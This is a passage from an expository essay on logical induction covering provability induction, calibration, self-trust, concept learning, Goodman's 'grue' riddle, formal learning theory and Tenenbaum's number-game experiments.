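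Arithmetic is less clear, since most people think a statement about the whole numbers is true or false even if the axioms can't prove or disprove it. Yuan describes coherent credences over Peano arithmetic as uncertainty about which model of the axioms (any structure in which they hold) is the "true" natural numbers. An answer posted under *Updating on the observations "ϕ(n) for all 0≤n≤N", the probability of ∀nϕ(n)* uses this idea to explain why the credence in a true statement about every number can stay below 1. A logical inductor has no way to determine whether its statements are about the ordinary numbers or a structure with extra ones.

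If a program runs forever but Peano arithmetic cannot prove that it does, a logical inductor over Peano arithmetic does not converge to credence 1 that the program runs forever. A person who knew that the axioms leave the matter open could assign credence 1, because if the program halted, the axioms could prove it by tracing the run. The inductor lacks that information. On each day, its only evidence is that no proof has appeared yet, which would also be the case if the program were going to halt much later.

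A cruder method could get every case of this kind right in the limit by pricing "it never halts" at $1 until the program halts. But it would be certain of statements that the axioms do not prove. Tarski's theorem also implies that no computable method can get every statement of arithmetic right, even in the limit. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* discusses avoiding the same theorem, for credences that obey Gaifman's condition, by defining them only for elementary sentences about empirical matters. It calls this "rather unsatisfying" because the reasoner has no credences about arithmetic. A logical inductor at least has a credence for every sentence, and in the limit those credences are coherent.

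The leftover freedom matters, though, because 50% and 75% are equally acceptable limits for X, and more computation will not make the two inductors agree. In Solomonoff's mixture, new data usually reduce the influence of the programming language. But the deductive process never settles a sentence that the axioms leave open, so the 75% reflects the inductor's traders as much as anything about X.

Stronger axioms can settle sentences on which logical inductors disagree. ZFC proves that Peano arithmetic is consistent, so every logical inductor over ZFC converges to a credence of 1 that it is. As Garrabrant and colleagues note, it is easy to condition non-dogmatic beliefs on sentences that nobody has yet proved or disproved. A mathematician who becomes convinced of a new axiom can therefore add it to an existing logical inductor without starting again. Inductors that disagreed about the axiom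 will agree once it has been added to each of them.

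## Learning patterns before they are proved

Garrabrant and colleagues value logical inductors mainly because they form good beliefs early. If a fast program can list a sequence of theorems, a logical inductor learns to believe them, often long before the deductive process proves them. Like a logical inductor, a program that prices each sentence at $0 until its proof appears, and at $1 afterwards, becomes certain of every theorem in the limit, but it never believes a theorem before the proof appears.

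Early beliefs are useful to anyone who has to act before a proof is available. *Math for AI safety* (2026) discusses programs that play games against each other and can read each other's code. One of them, FairBot, cooperates if it can prove within a fixed budget of computation that its opponent will cooperate. This search either succeeds or fails, whereas a logical inductor could give a probability that the opponent will cooperate and revise it while the search continues.

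### Provability induction

Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but the axioms cannot prove this in general. They can still prove it for any particular input, because a record of the program running on that input is a proof. Let A<sub>n</sub> be the sentence "on input n, the program outputs 0, 1 or 2". Writing A<sub>n</sub> takes little time, since it only requires copying out the program and the number n, but proving A<sub>n</sub> may take far longer.

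A sequence of sentences is efficiently computable if a program can write the nth one in a number of steps polynomial in n. The theorem that Garrabrant and colleagues call provability induction states that for any efficiently computable sequence of theorems,

P<sub>n</sub>(A<sub>n</sub>) → 1 as n → ∞.

If the axioms refute every sentence in the sequence, the credences go to 0 instead. The length of the proofs makes no difference. Even if the proof of A<sub>n</sub> doesn't appear until day 10<sup>n</sup>, the inductor's credence in A<sub>n</sub> on day n is above 99% for all large enough n.

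A simple trader enforces this.

1. Wait for a day n on which A<sub>n</sub> costs less than 90 cents, and buy one share.
2. Hold the share until the deductive process settles A<sub>n</sub>. The share is then worth $1 in every remaining world, so the trader has gained at least 10 cents.
3. Return to step 1.

The trader never has more than 90 cents at risk. If A<sub>n</sub> cost less than 90 cents on infinitely many days n, the trader's gains would have no limit, so in a logical inductor the price must eventually stay at 90 cents or above. The same argument works for 99 cents or any other price below $1.

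The full proof also makes the trader's orders continuous, as the proof of convergence did. The trader must run in polynomial time, but checking whether A<sub>n</sub> is settled may take longer. It therefore limits each check to a number of steps that grows from day to day, and treats the sentence as unsettled until a check succeeds. It may detect a proof late, but it loses no money because of the delay.

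Two further theorems relate the inductor's credence in the nth sentence on day n to its credence on later days. If the limit credences in a sequence follow an efficiently computable pattern, the inductor learns to keep its credence in the nth sentence close to that pattern on every day from n onwards. And if the price of the nth sentence always reaches at least 60 cents on day n or later, the price on day n can't stay below 60 cents by any fixed margin. Otherwise a trader could keep buying early and selling at the higher price. The inductor can also learn faster than one sentence a day. The sentences A<sub>1</sub>, A<sub>4</sub>, A<sub>9</sub> and so on form an efficiently computable sequence too, so the inductor learns to believe the (n<sup>2</sup>)th sentence by day n.

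Garrabrant and colleagues compare learning patterns before they are proved to the mathematician G. H. Hardy's experience with Srinivasa Ramanujan, a fellow mathematician who often stated results without proof. Hardy tried to verify these results, and after checking enough of them, he could reasonably trust the next one before he had a proof.

The theorem doesn't specify when this trust begins. The trader above waits for one proof before it bets again, so if proofs arrive slowly, the market may misprice the sequence for a very long time before the trader makes much money. A cleverer trader could profit sooner, but there is no general deadline.

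### Trust in axioms and in programs

Provability induction lets a logical inductor over Peano arithmetic learn to trust those axioms, even though they cannot prove their own consistency. Let f be any computable function, however fast it grows, and let C<sub>n</sub> be "no proof of a contradiction from Peano arithmetic has f(n) or fewer symbols". If Peano arithmetic is consistent, it can prove each C<sub>n</sub> by checking the finitely many proofs of that length or shorter. Each C<sub>n</sub> is also quick to write, because it can mention f(n) without calculating it. The credence in C<sub>n</sub> on day n therefore goes to 1, although the limit credence that Peano arithmetic is consistent is below 1.

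The same holds for any other consistent theory whose axioms a program can list, including stronger ones such as ZFC. This alone is not impressive, because a program that treated every theory as consistent until it found a contradiction would do equally well, though it would also treat every inconsistent theory as consistent until then. For any efficiently computable list of inconsistent theories, the probability that a logical inductor assigns on day n to the nth theory being consistent approaches 0 as n grows, even if the shortest contradictions are extremely long.

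The inductor also learns patterns in whether programs halt. If every program on an efficiently computable list halts, the inductor learns to expect this, however long they run. If every program on the list provably runs forever, it learns that too. If they run forever but the axioms can't prove it, the inductor still learns not to expect the nth program to halt within f(n) steps, for any computable f. This is consistent with Alan Turing's proof that no program can decide in every case whether another program halts, because nobody can compute when the inductor's credences about a particular program will become reliable.

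### Alternatives that exclude each other

The slow program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on each input, but provability induction doesn't determine which. A logical inductor still learns to make the prices of the three possibilities add up to about $1 by day n. Otherwise a trader could sell or buy all three and profit once the program finished, as in the earlier example of two incompatible sentences about a digit of pi.

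Garrabrant and colleagues extend this to any linear relationship between truth values that a program can write out in polynomial time. Suppose we have a sequence of groups of seven sentences, and exactly three sentences in each group are true, but it is hard to tell which. The inductor learns to make its seven credences in each new group add up to about 3. If it later finds that one of the sentences is false, the other six credences must rise to compensate. Likewise, if one program's failure always implies that another outputs 0, the inductor learns to give the output of 0 at least as much credence as the failure.

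These traders don't need to predict the truth of any single sentence. Solomonoff's predictor, by contrast, mixes hypotheses that each assign probabilities to the whole sequence of data, so it can miss a pattern that covers only part of the sequence. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, gives the example of a sequence where every even-numbered bit repeats the bit before it, while the odd-numbered bits follow no computable rule. The ordinary universal semimeasure can fail to learn this pattern, though a version rescaled so that its probabilities add up to 1 does learn it. A trader that bets only on the repetition doesn't need a hypothesis about the odd-numbered bits.

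### Frequencies, and the digits of pi

For many efficiently computable sequences of sentences, no fast program can separate the true sentences from the false ones. For such a sequence, a logical inductor learns how often the sentences are true.

The precise statement uses selection rules, which give each sentence in the sequence a weight between 0 and 1. The weights must add up to infinity, so that a rule can't select only a few favorable sentences. They may depend on market prices, but only through the kind of continuous formula that a polynomial-time trader could write. A sequence of sentences, each of which the axioms prove or refute, is pseudorandom with frequency p if the weighted share of true sentences tends to p under every such rule. If the sequence is also efficiently computable, then P<sub>n</sub>(A<sub>n</sub>) → p.

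To see why, suppose the frequency is 10% but the price keeps falling to 5 cents. A trader buys at that price, holding no more than one unsettled share at a time. Its purchases are a selection of the kind in the definition, so about 10% of them must pay out. A thousand shares cost $50 and bring in about $100. An unlucky start can cost the trader only a finite amount, because the frequency must eventually settle at 10%. Provability induction is the special case in which the frequency is 100%.

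Garrabrant and colleagues often illustrate this with the claim that a logical inductor gives about 10% to "the nth digit of pi is a 7" when n is large, provided that the digits are hard to predict. That condition fails for the nth digit on day n, because known formulas give the first n digits of pi in a number of steps polynomial in n. A program can therefore calculate the nth digit after the decimal point and write either "the nth digit is a 7" or "the nth digit is not a 7", whichever is true. The first 7 is the thirteenth digit, so the program writes twelve negative sentences before its first positive one. These sentences are an efficiently computable sequence of theorems, so the inductor learns to give the nth sentence a probability close to 1 by day n. Its probability that the nth digit is a 7 is then close to 1 or 0, not 10%.

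The 10% applies to digits too far out to compute in time. Garrabrant and colleagues' example uses the digit at position Ack(n, n), where Ack is the Ackermann function. Its values for n = 1, 2 and 3 are 3, 7 and 61, and the value for n = 4 has far more digits than there are atoms in the observable universe. The sentence about the digit is easy to write because it only names the position. Position 10<sup>n</sup> is a less extreme choice that also works, because the known methods for finding a digit take at least roughly as many steps as its position number.

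| Position of the digit | Can a polynomial-time trader compute it on day n? | Credence on day n that it is a 7, for large n |
|---|---|---|
| n | Yes | Near 1 or 0 |
| n<sup>2</sup> | Yes | Near 1 or 0 |
| 10<sup>n</sup> | Not by known methods | About 10%, if the digits are pseudorandom |
| Ack(n, n) | Not by known methods | About 10%, if the digits are pseudorandom |

The same digit can appear in more than one row. The millionth digit is the sixth entry in the list of positions 10<sup>n</sup> and the millionth in the list of positions n. Ignoring how long the inductor takes to learn each pattern, its credence that this digit is a 7 would be about 10% on day 6 and close to 1 or 0 by day 1,000,000. The 10% is temporary because the inductor's credence in every sentence of this kind converges to exactly 1 or 0.

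A complaint from 2026 is that a logical inductor must learn the nth binary digit of pi by day n, which no sensible reasoner would do. Nobody knows a way to guess the next digit from the digits before it, so a sensible reasoner, on this view, would give each digit a 50% chance of being 1 until it had computed that digit.

But by day n, the inductor has had time to compute the digit. A polynomial-time trader can calculate it from scratch that day, and a logical inductor has more computing time than any such trader. With that much time, a reasoner who still answered 50% would be ignoring an easy calculation. For digits that the inductor doesn't have time to compute, it gives the same 50% as the sensible reasoner. If the complaint depends on an inductor having to learn every computable sequence this way, it also overstates the theorem, because provability induction covers only sequences that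 a program can write out in polynomial time.

The complaint is stronger as an objection to the amount of computation required. Someone with a short life may have no reason to compute digits of pi, but a reasoner that meets the criterion can't neglect them in favour of more useful subjects. The criterion would require less if it used a narrower class of traders. Garrabrant and colleagues note that their method would also work with traders limited to linear time. Such traders might not have time to compute the nth digit on day n, and the market's probabilities could then reasonably stay near 10%.

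### Calibration and bias

A forecaster is well calibrated if about 80% of the statements to which it gives a probability of 80% are true, and likewise for other probabilities. Suppose the axioms prove or disprove every sentence in an efficiently computable sequence, and on infinitely many days n a logical inductor gives the nth sentence a probability near 80%. If the share of true sentences among those given about 80% converges, it converges to about 80%. If it doesn't converge, it still returns close to 80% infinitely often.

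The condition matters because sentences can be true or false in large groups. Suppose the sentences come in clusters, with 1 sentence in the first, 10 in the second, 100 in the third and so on. Each cluster is assigned a far-out digit of pi, and its sentences are all true if that digit is even and all false if it is odd. A reasoner that can't compute the digits should give each sentence a probability of 50%. But each new cluster makes up about 90% of all the sentences so far, so the share of true sentences is at least 90% after a true cluster and at most about 10% after a false one. The reasoner therefore looks badly calibrated most of the time, even though each of its credences was reasonable.

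Good calibration is also easy to fake. Suppose a forecaster gives 80% to 100 statements, of which only 60 are true. It can fix its record by also giving 80% to 100 statements that it knows to be true, since 160 out of 200 is 80%. Garrabrant and colleagues prove a stronger property, unbiasedness, which applies to any selection of sentences that a rule of the kind described above can make. For each selection, they consider the average difference between the price and the truth value (1 for true, 0 for false). If this average converges, it converges to 0, and if not, it still returns close to 0 infinitely often. A rule that could pick out the 100 certain statements would reveal the forecaster's error, because it prices them 20 cents too low.

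With good feedback, the average always converges to 0. Good feedback roughly requires the selected sentences to be far enough apart that a polynomial-time program can find out whether one is true before the inductor has to assign a probability to the next. Unpredictable clusters don't usually provide such feedback, but a broader version of the theorem on pseudorandom sequences shows that the inductor still learns to give each sentence in these clusters about 50%, assuming the digits are hard to predict. This version uses frequencies only over selections so sparse that each sentence can be settled before the next one comes.

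Kusum derives calibration and a weighted form of unbiasedness on every sequence of bits, for a version of Solomonoff's predictor that uses a reflective oracle. Such an oracle answers questions about the behaviour of programs that can themselves consult it. This guarantee is stronger than a logical inductor's, which is less surprising given that the predictor always sees one bit before it predicts the next, whereas a logical inductor may have to assign probabilities to a billion sentences before the first is settled. The reflective predictor is also harder to compute, because the available constructions make the oracle computable only in the limit.

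### Beliefs about its own beliefs

According to Mercier and colleagues, Gaifman and Marc Snir showed in 1982 that a language able to express arithmetic can also define probabilities for its own sentences. A program computes a logical inductor's prices, so the inductor's language can describe them too. The inductor can therefore have a credence in the sentence "my credence in A on day n is above 70%".

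A logical inductor learns to judge statements about its own credences correctly, except very close to the boundary. Garrabrant and colleagues prove this for any efficiently computable sequence of sentences A<sub>n</sub> and any efficiently computable margin that shrinks towards 0. For example, the inductor's credence in "my credence in A<sub>n</sub> is above 70%" is close to 1 if its credence in A<sub>n</sub> on day n is above 70% by more than the margin, and close to 0 if it is below 70% by more than the margin. The errors shrink to 0 as n grows. The theorem gives no guarantee for credences within the margin.

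Some margin is unavoidable. In the earlier example, a sentence S is true exactly when the reasoner's credence in S today is below 50%. Suppose the reasoner knows its own credences exactly, and gives the same credence to S and to "my credence in S is below 50%" because it knows they are equivalent.

1. If its credence in S is below 50%, it is certain of this, so its credence in S is 100%.
2. If its credence in S is 50% or more, it is certain that S is false, so its credence in S is 0.

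Both cases are contradictory, so no such reasoner is possible. Now suppose its self-knowledge is slightly blurred, so that its credence in "my credence in S is below 50%" falls in a straight line from 100% to 0% as its credence in S rises from 49% to 51%. When its credence in S is 50%, its credence in that statement is also 50%, and the contradiction disappears. Exact self-knowledge fails because the required credence jumps from 100% to 0% without passing through the values in between.

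A logical inductor's credences can converge even on sentences about those credences. Let S<sub>n</sub> be true exactly when the inductor's credence in S<sub>n</sub> on day n is below p, where p is any fraction between 0 and 1. Then that credence, P<sub>n</sub>(S<sub>n</sub>), approaches p as n grows. If p is 80%, traders profit by buying below 80 cents and selling above it, so the price can't keep straying from 80 cents by any fixed amount.

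Each S<sub>n</sub> is true or false, because the price on day n is either below 80 cents or not, so the 80% is a credence rather than a degree of truth. The price eventually gets so close to 80 cents that no efficient trader can profit by guessing which side it is on. If the share of true sentences converges, unbiasedness implies that it converges to 80%, which means that the price is slightly below 80 cents on about four days in five. Once day n has passed, anyone with enough time can calculate that day's price and determine whether S<sub>n</sub> is true.

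Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to a friend with a precise brain scanner who asks how confident you are that, at 10 o'clock tomorrow, your confidence in this claim will be below 80%. Becoming sure either way would make you wrong, because the claim is true only if your confidence in it is below 80%. The only stable response is to keep your confidence so close to 80% that you can't tell whether the scanner will show a value above or below it.

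Reflective oracles avoid the paradox in a similar way. As Kusum explains, a program can query such an oracle about whether the probability that another program outputs 1 is above some threshold. When the probability is exactly at the threshold, the oracle may answer at random. Logical inductors get a similar effect by requiring traders' orders to be continuous, which in practice stops traders from reading prices with unlimited precision.

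### Trust in its future beliefs

If a reasoner's current evidence leads it to expect that it will be more confident in a claim tomorrow, it should be more confident in that claim today. Logical inductors learn to do this. For an efficiently computable sequence of sentences, an inductor's credence in A<sub>n</sub> on day n approaches, as n grows, the credence it expects to have in A<sub>n</sub> on a later day, such as day 2n or day 10<sup>n</sup>.

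On day n, the value the inductor "expects" for an unknown quantity X between 0 and 1 is the average of its prices for the n sentences "X is above 0", "X is above 1/n" and so on, up to "X is above (n − 1)/n". If these prices are 1, 1, 0.6 and 0.2 on day 4, the expected value is 2.8/4 = 0.7.

Suppose A costs 50 cents today, but today's market prices imply an expected price of 70 cents on some later day. A trader can profit whatever the later price is.

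1. Today, buy a share in A for 50 cents.
2. Also sell, for 70 cents, a bundle of shares whose payout is approximately the later price of A.
3. On the later day, sell the share in A. The money from the sale covers the payout on the bundle, apart from a small rounding error.

The trader keeps about 20 cents. If such gaps kept appearing, the trader could repeat the trade without limit, so in a logical inductor the gaps must shrink to zero.

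Garrabrant and colleagues proved a related property, which they call self-trust. Roughly, if the inductor learned that its later credence in A will be above 95%, it would now give A at least about 95%, even if it currently considers A unlikely. The condition "above 95%" has to take effect gradually, for the same reason as before. If A is true exactly when the inductor's later credence in A is below 50%, then learning that this credence will be 50% or more should make the inductor reject A rather than trust its later credence. If it learns only that the later credence will be extremely close to 50%, it gives A about 50%.

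This trust is partly justified, since the later credences draw on more proofs and computation. But it doesn't guarantee that any given future belief is sensible, because the criterion allows any prices on finitely many days. Self-trust also isn't evidence that a credence is correct when the axioms neither prove nor disprove the sentence, because two inductors can disagree about such a sentence forever while each learns to trust its own future beliefs.

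## Which concepts a logical inductor gets exactly right

A logical inductor gets a concept C exactly right, by the test described earlier for PRIME NUMBER, if its credence in each of the sentences C(1), C(2) and so on converges to 1 when the sentence is true and to 0 when it is false. Garrabrant and colleagues state their theorems for sentences, so the claims below about particular concepts are inferences from them. Except where noted, the axioms are assumed to prove only truths and to be strong enough to describe computations, as Peano arithmetic is.

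### Three predicates

Let C(n) be "n is prime". The axioms prove or disprove C(n) for every n, because a proof only has to check the possible divisors one by one. The inductor's credence in C(n) therefore goes to 1 for primes such as 7 and to 0 for other numbers such as 9.

A program can test whether n is prime by trying every smaller divisor, which takes a number of steps polynomial in n. A logical inductor therefore learns to recognize primes early and keeps what it has learned. From some day onwards, on each day n, its credence that a number is prime is within one percentage point of the truth for every number up to n. If this stage has begun by day 5,000, for example, the inductor is nearly certain of the right answer for every number up to 5,000 on that day.

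LIA never has the whole concept on any one day, although every individual error eventually disappears. Each day it prices finitely many sentences and sets the price of all the others to 0, so it gives a credence of 0 to "n is prime" for infinitely many primes n.

Now let C(n) be "program n halts", for some numbered list of all programs. The credence goes to 1 if the program halts, and to 0 if the axioms prove that it runs forever. But some programs run forever although the axioms can't prove it. Otherwise we could decide whether any program halts by running it while searching for a proof that it never stops, which Turing's theorem rules out. For these programs, non-dogmatism keeps the limit credence strictly between 0 and 1.

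One of these programs searches for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic and halts if it finds one. Two logical inductors over Peano arithmetic can disagree forever about whether it halts, as the reweighting described earlier shows.

A logical inductor's limit credence in "program n halts" is exactly 1 if the program halts and below 1 if it doesn't, so anyone who could see the exact limits could tell exactly which programs halt. Nobody can do this from the prices on finitely many days, since a price of 99.99 cents might still rise to $1 or might stay where it is.

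The axioms settle every case of "program n halts within a million steps", so a logical inductor gets that concept exactly right. "Program n halts on every input" is harder to get right than plain halting, because the axioms can't prove some of its true cases and can't refute some of its false ones. No program can get every case of it right, even in the limit.

For the third predicate, suppose the language contains a symbol Q that no axiom mentions. The axioms neither prove nor refute Q(1), Q(2) or any other case, so each limit credence lies strictly between 0 and 1. The axioms don't determine the extension of Q, so these intermediate credences are not a failure of the inductor.

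| Predicate | Limit credence where it is true | Limit credence where it is false |
|---|---|---|
| n is prime | 1 | 0 |
| Program n halts | 1 | 0 if the axioms refute it, otherwise between 0 and 1 |
| Program n halts on every input | 1 if the axioms prove it, otherwise between 0 and 1 | 0 if the axioms refute it, otherwise between 0 and 1 |
| Q(n), which no axiom mentions | No correct answer; between 0 and 1 | No correct answer; between 0 and 1 |

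In general, a logical inductor gets a concept exactly right if and only if the axioms settle every case. A program that only searched for proofs would eventually get these concepts right too, but it would form no beliefs about a case until it found a proof.

### Dependence on axioms and definitions

Whether the inductor gets a concept right depends on how the concept is defined as well as on which things it applies to. For example, "n is prime" and "n is prime, and Peano arithmetic is consistent" are true of exactly the same numbers, because Peano arithmetic is consistent. A logical inductor over Peano arithmetic gives 9 a limit credence of 0 under either definition. It gives 7, like every other prime, a limit credence of 1 under the first definition, but under the second that credence is only its limit credence that Peano arithmetic is consistent, which is below 1.

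The axioms matter too, because a consistent theory can prove falsehoods. If we add the false axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent" to Peano arithmetic, the theory stays consistent, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. A logical inductor over the enlarged theory becomes certain in the limit that a search for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic halts, although it never does. The inductor still gets the primes right, because any consistent theory that can carry out the divisions settles correctly whether each number is prime.

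### No signal of success

A reasoner may get a concept right and have no way to know it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes William James's remark that "no bell tolls" when science has found the right answer. A logical inductor does get something like this signal for a single number. Once the deductive process has published "97 is prime", the question is answered, even if the price takes longer to settle.

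The reasoner gets no such signal for the concept as a whole. The theorems guarantee that, after some day, the inductor is nearly right on each day n about every number up to n, but they put no limit on how late that day comes. A million correct verdicts in a row don't show that the day has come, since the criterion allows mistakes on any finite number of days. With halting, the reasoner may never get a signal even for a single program.

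A schoolchild who has learned to test for divisors seems better off than LIA. The test is a short rule that covers every number, and a mathematician can prove that it works. Someone with the rule and the proof already knows that the concept is right, even though nobody will ever apply it to every number. LIA's beliefs on a given day are a finite list of prices, not a rule. The nearest equivalent to the child's test is inside one of the traders.

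### A language fixed in advance

All the predicates discussed so far were available to the inductor from the start. Garrabrant and colleagues choose a formal language before they define markets or traders, and the algorithm never adds symbols to it. Every market assigns a price to each sentence of that language.

This restriction still allows many concepts, because the language includes every predicate definable from its basic symbols. For example, Peano arithmetic has no basic symbol for "prime", but it can express "n is greater than 1 and is not the product of two smaller numbers". The language also has a formula for every set of numbers whose membership a computer program can decide. Most sets of numbers have no formula, because there are more sets than formulas. By Tarski's theorem, one of these is the set of code numbers of true sentences of arithmetic.

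An inductor can also take on new concepts from outside if its language has enough spare symbols, such as Q. Uniform non-dogmatism allows for theories about such symbols. For instance, an inductor can start with pure logic and an unused symbol "∈", and someone can then condition it on the axioms of ZFC, which make the symbol mean "is a member of". An axiom such as "for every n, Q(n) holds exactly when n is the sum of two squares" could introduce a simpler concept in the same way.

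Traders can also group things in ways that no traded sentence describes. Suppose a trader's program uses a calculation to divide numbers into two groups and buys shares only in sentences about the first group. The calculation functions partly as a concept, since it treats different things alike and guides the trader's predictions about them. If the grouping is useful, the trader makes money and the prices come to reflect the grouping. A language that can describe computations contains a sentence describing the grouping, but no one has to trade that sentence.

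The logical induction criterion does not reward a trader for introducing a useful definition, because traders profit only when prices are wrong. Suppose the deductive process has published a definition of Q(n) as "n is the sum of two squares". Then a share in Q(5) and a share in "5 is the sum of two squares" pay the same amount in every remaining world. If their prices differ, a trader can profit from the difference, which pushes the prices together. But the trader would profit just as much from a useless definition. Traders also cannot add definitions, because they only place orders.

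A person with limited time and memory has good reason to coin words. If each of 30 definitions uses the one before it twice, writing out the last in full takes about a billion copies of the first notion. A trader can use such shortcuts in its own program to save steps, but traders can't share them, because prices are the only information one trader gets about another. Logical induction therefore describes how a reasoner could come to use its concepts correctly, but not how it gets new ones.

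### Goodman's "grue"

A reasoner with a fixed language must also decide which of the language's predicates to use when generalising. The philosopher Nelson Goodman made this problem famous in lectures published in 1954 as *Fact, Fiction and Forecast*. According to *The New Riddle of Induction*, Goodman thought that David Hume's problem of justifying induction had been dissolved and that a different one remained.

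Goodman's predicate "grue" applies to things examined before some time t if they are green, and to all other things if they are blue. If every emerald examined before t has been green, then every one has also been grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But the first generalisation implies that the next emerald, examined at t, will be green, and the second implies that it will be blue. As *Goodman's new riddle of induction* explains, this means that not every generalisation is confirmed by its instances.

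The objection that "grue" is artificial because its definition mentions a time depends on the starting vocabulary. Let "bleen" apply to things examined before t if they are blue, and to all other things if they are green. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before t, and bleen otherwise", so "green" would look artificial to them.

The logical induction criterion doesn't favour "green" either. Suppose the language has the basic sentences "emerald n is green" and "emerald n is blue" for every n, and the only axioms are that each emerald is exactly one of the two. Suppose also that a logical inductor's probability that the eleventh emerald is green, given that the first ten are, is 90% in the limit. We can build a second table of prices in two steps.

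1. Take any sentence and swap "green" and "blue" wherever it mentions the eleventh emerald or a later one.
2. Give the original sentence the price that the first inductor gives to the swapped one.

If a trader exploited the second table, another trader could exploit the first by making the same swaps in its orders. The axioms treat the two colours alike, so the second table is also a logical inductor over the same axioms. After ten green emeralds, it assigns 90% probability to the eleventh being blue.

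If the emeralds stay green, the second inductor's limit beliefs adapt. Suppose they give a probability of at least 1/1000 to the first n emeralds all being green, however large n is. Then, as green emeralds appear, the probability that the next one is green can be one half or less at most nine times, because ten such steps would bring the probability of them all being green below 1/1000. But the criterion sets no minimum for that starting probability. If it were 1/2<sup>1,000,000</sup>, the inductor could wrongly expect a blue emerald a million times.

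How strongly a logical inductor initially favours green over grue depends on the programming language and the order of the traders. In LIA, a trader in tenth place that bets on green has about a million times the starting weight of one in thirtieth place that bets on grue, and a different list could reverse this. The Occam bound also favours sentences that a short program can print, and the language determines which programs are short. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that the theorem holds for any language, because changing the language only changes the constant. But for a reasoner that runs for only a short time, the constant may determine whether it ever stops expecting blue emeralds.

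Arithmetic also has predicates like "grue". One example is "n is either below a million and prime, or at least a million and not prime". The axioms settle every case, so a logical inductor gets this concept exactly right, just as it does with "n is prime", though few people would think the two concepts equally good.

### Counting changes of mind

Formal learning theory, which studies methods that reliably settle on the right answer, gives a reason to prefer "all emeralds are green" that doesn't depend on vocabulary. In *Means-Ends Epistemology*, Schulte (2001) considers a reasoner who examines emeralds one at a time. The predicate grue(t) switches from meaning green to meaning blue at emerald t. The reasoner assumes that either all emeralds are green or all are grue(t) for some t, and has to find out which.

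The natural rule is to conjecture "all green" until a blue emerald appears at some position t, and then to switch to "all grue(t)". This rule always settles on the right answer. A rule that always predicts that the next emerald will be the first blue one never does if all emeralds are green.

Another rule might start with "all grue(3)" and switch to "all green" if the third emerald is green. It also gets the right answer eventually, but it may have to switch hypotheses more often.

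| What is true | Changes of mind, starting with "all green" | Changes of mind, starting with "all grue(3)" |
|---|---|---|
| All green | 0 | 1 |
| All grue(3) | 1 | 0 |
| All grue(10) | 1 | 2 |

The argument applies to any reliable rule that conjectures "all grue(t)" while every emerald so far has been green. If green emeralds keep coming, the rule must eventually switch to "all green" to reach the truth. A blue emerald may then appear and force a second change, whereas the natural rule never needs more than one.

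A rule could also keep to one change by withholding any conjecture for a while, so Schulte adds the requirement that no other reliable rule settles on the truth at least as soon in every case and sooner in some. Schulte and Kevin Kelly showed that the natural rule is the only reliable one that meets this requirement and also minimizes the maximum number of changes.

The reason is that the hypotheses differ in a way that doesn't depend on language. If all emeralds are grue(10), observing nine green emeralds followed by a blue one establishes it, whereas if all emeralds are green, no finite number of observations can establish that. Describing the observations in terms of grue and bleen doesn't change which hypotheses they rule out. The Stanford Encyclopedia uses this difference to measure simplicity. It first removes every hypothesis that some finite set of observations could establish, which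 includes all the grue hypotheses. It then repeats this step with the remaining hypotheses and counts those that survive longer as simpler. By this measure, "all green" is the simplest hypothesis in either language.

This is a better answer than saying that "grue" sounds odd, but it depends heavily on which alternatives the reasoner considers. If the only hypotheses are "all green" and "all grue(t)" for one fixed t, neither predicate has an advantage, because a reasoner who conjectures either one may have to withdraw it once, at emerald t. A reasoner who waits until then never has to withdraw anything, but takes longer to reach a conclusion. The logical induction criterion contains nothing like this answer, since it allows any finite number of changes of mind.

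With other alternatives, the same reasoning favours "grue". In 2000 the philosopher David Chart constructed such a case, using predicates for emeralds that are green at first, then blue for a while, and then green forever. In a simple version, the first ten emeralds are green and there are three kinds of hypothesis: all emeralds are green, all are grue(11), or they turn blue at the eleventh and return to green at some later one.

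- A reasoner who conjectures "all green" may see a blue emerald at 11 and switch to "all grue(11)", then see a green one later and have to switch again.
- A reasoner who conjectures "all grue(11)" changes at most once. If emerald 11 is green, "all green" is established. If it is blue, the conjecture stands unless green emeralds return, and their return settles the matter.

Schulte, in *What To Believe and What To Take Seriously*, accepted that Chart's construction was correct and took it to show that the theory has no bias towards "green". The theory gives a rule for choosing a hypothesis from a given set, but Schulte conceded that it doesn't determine which hypotheses belong in the set. That is a large concession, because much of people's objection to "grue" is that nobody should have taken it seriously.

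The result also depends on counting every change of mind equally. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a different standard, from Konstantin Genin and Kelly, which counts only changes from a true hypothesis to a false one. A reasoner who sees nothing but green emeralds and moves from "all grue(5)" to "all grue(6)" has swapped one false hypothesis for another, which doesn't count. Rules that conjecture one grue hypothesis after another can therefore meet this standard, provided they never give up "all green" once they have adopted it. The simplicity measure also requires some hypotheses that observations could conclusively establish or refute, but observations usually can't do either for statistical hypotheses. A million tails in a row are logically consistent with a coin that lands heads 90% of the time.

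Even where the argument works, it supports the same prediction in every language, so it can't give anyone a reason to prefer one language's concepts to another's. The best rule for someone who speaks the grue and bleen language is to expect emeralds that are grue before t and bleen afterwards, which are green emeralds. That person makes all the right predictions without having a word for "green".

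## How people form concepts from a few examples

Experiments can show which groupings people take seriously, which is a separate question from Goodman's puzzle about which ones a reasoner should take seriously. People often generalise confidently from three or four examples, so they must favour some concepts heavily from the start.

### The number game

In *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning*, the psychologist Tenenbaum describes a game he tried on eight people. They imagined a short computer program that accepts some of the numbers up to 100 and rejects the rest. It might accept only odd numbers, for example, or only numbers between 30 and 45. They saw one or four numbers, picked at random from those the program accepts, and rated how likely it was to accept each of 30 test numbers.

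| Examples shown | Ratings of other numbers |
|---|---|
| 16 | Fairly even, but slightly higher for 8 than for 9, and for 17 than for 87 |
| 16, 8, 2, 64 | Near 1 for powers of two and near 0 for the rest |
| 16, 23, 19, 20 | High close to the examples, and below 0.5 for numbers more than 2 or 3 beyond them |

The four powers of two also fit "even numbers" and "numbers under 80", but the participants overwhelmingly ignored those possibilities.

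Tenenbaum explains all three patterns with one Bayesian model. It has 5,083 hypotheses about which numbers the program accepts. Of these, 5,050 are runs of consecutive numbers, such as 16 to 23, and the other 33 are mathematical properties, such as being prime or a multiple of ten. The 33 properties share half of the starting probability.

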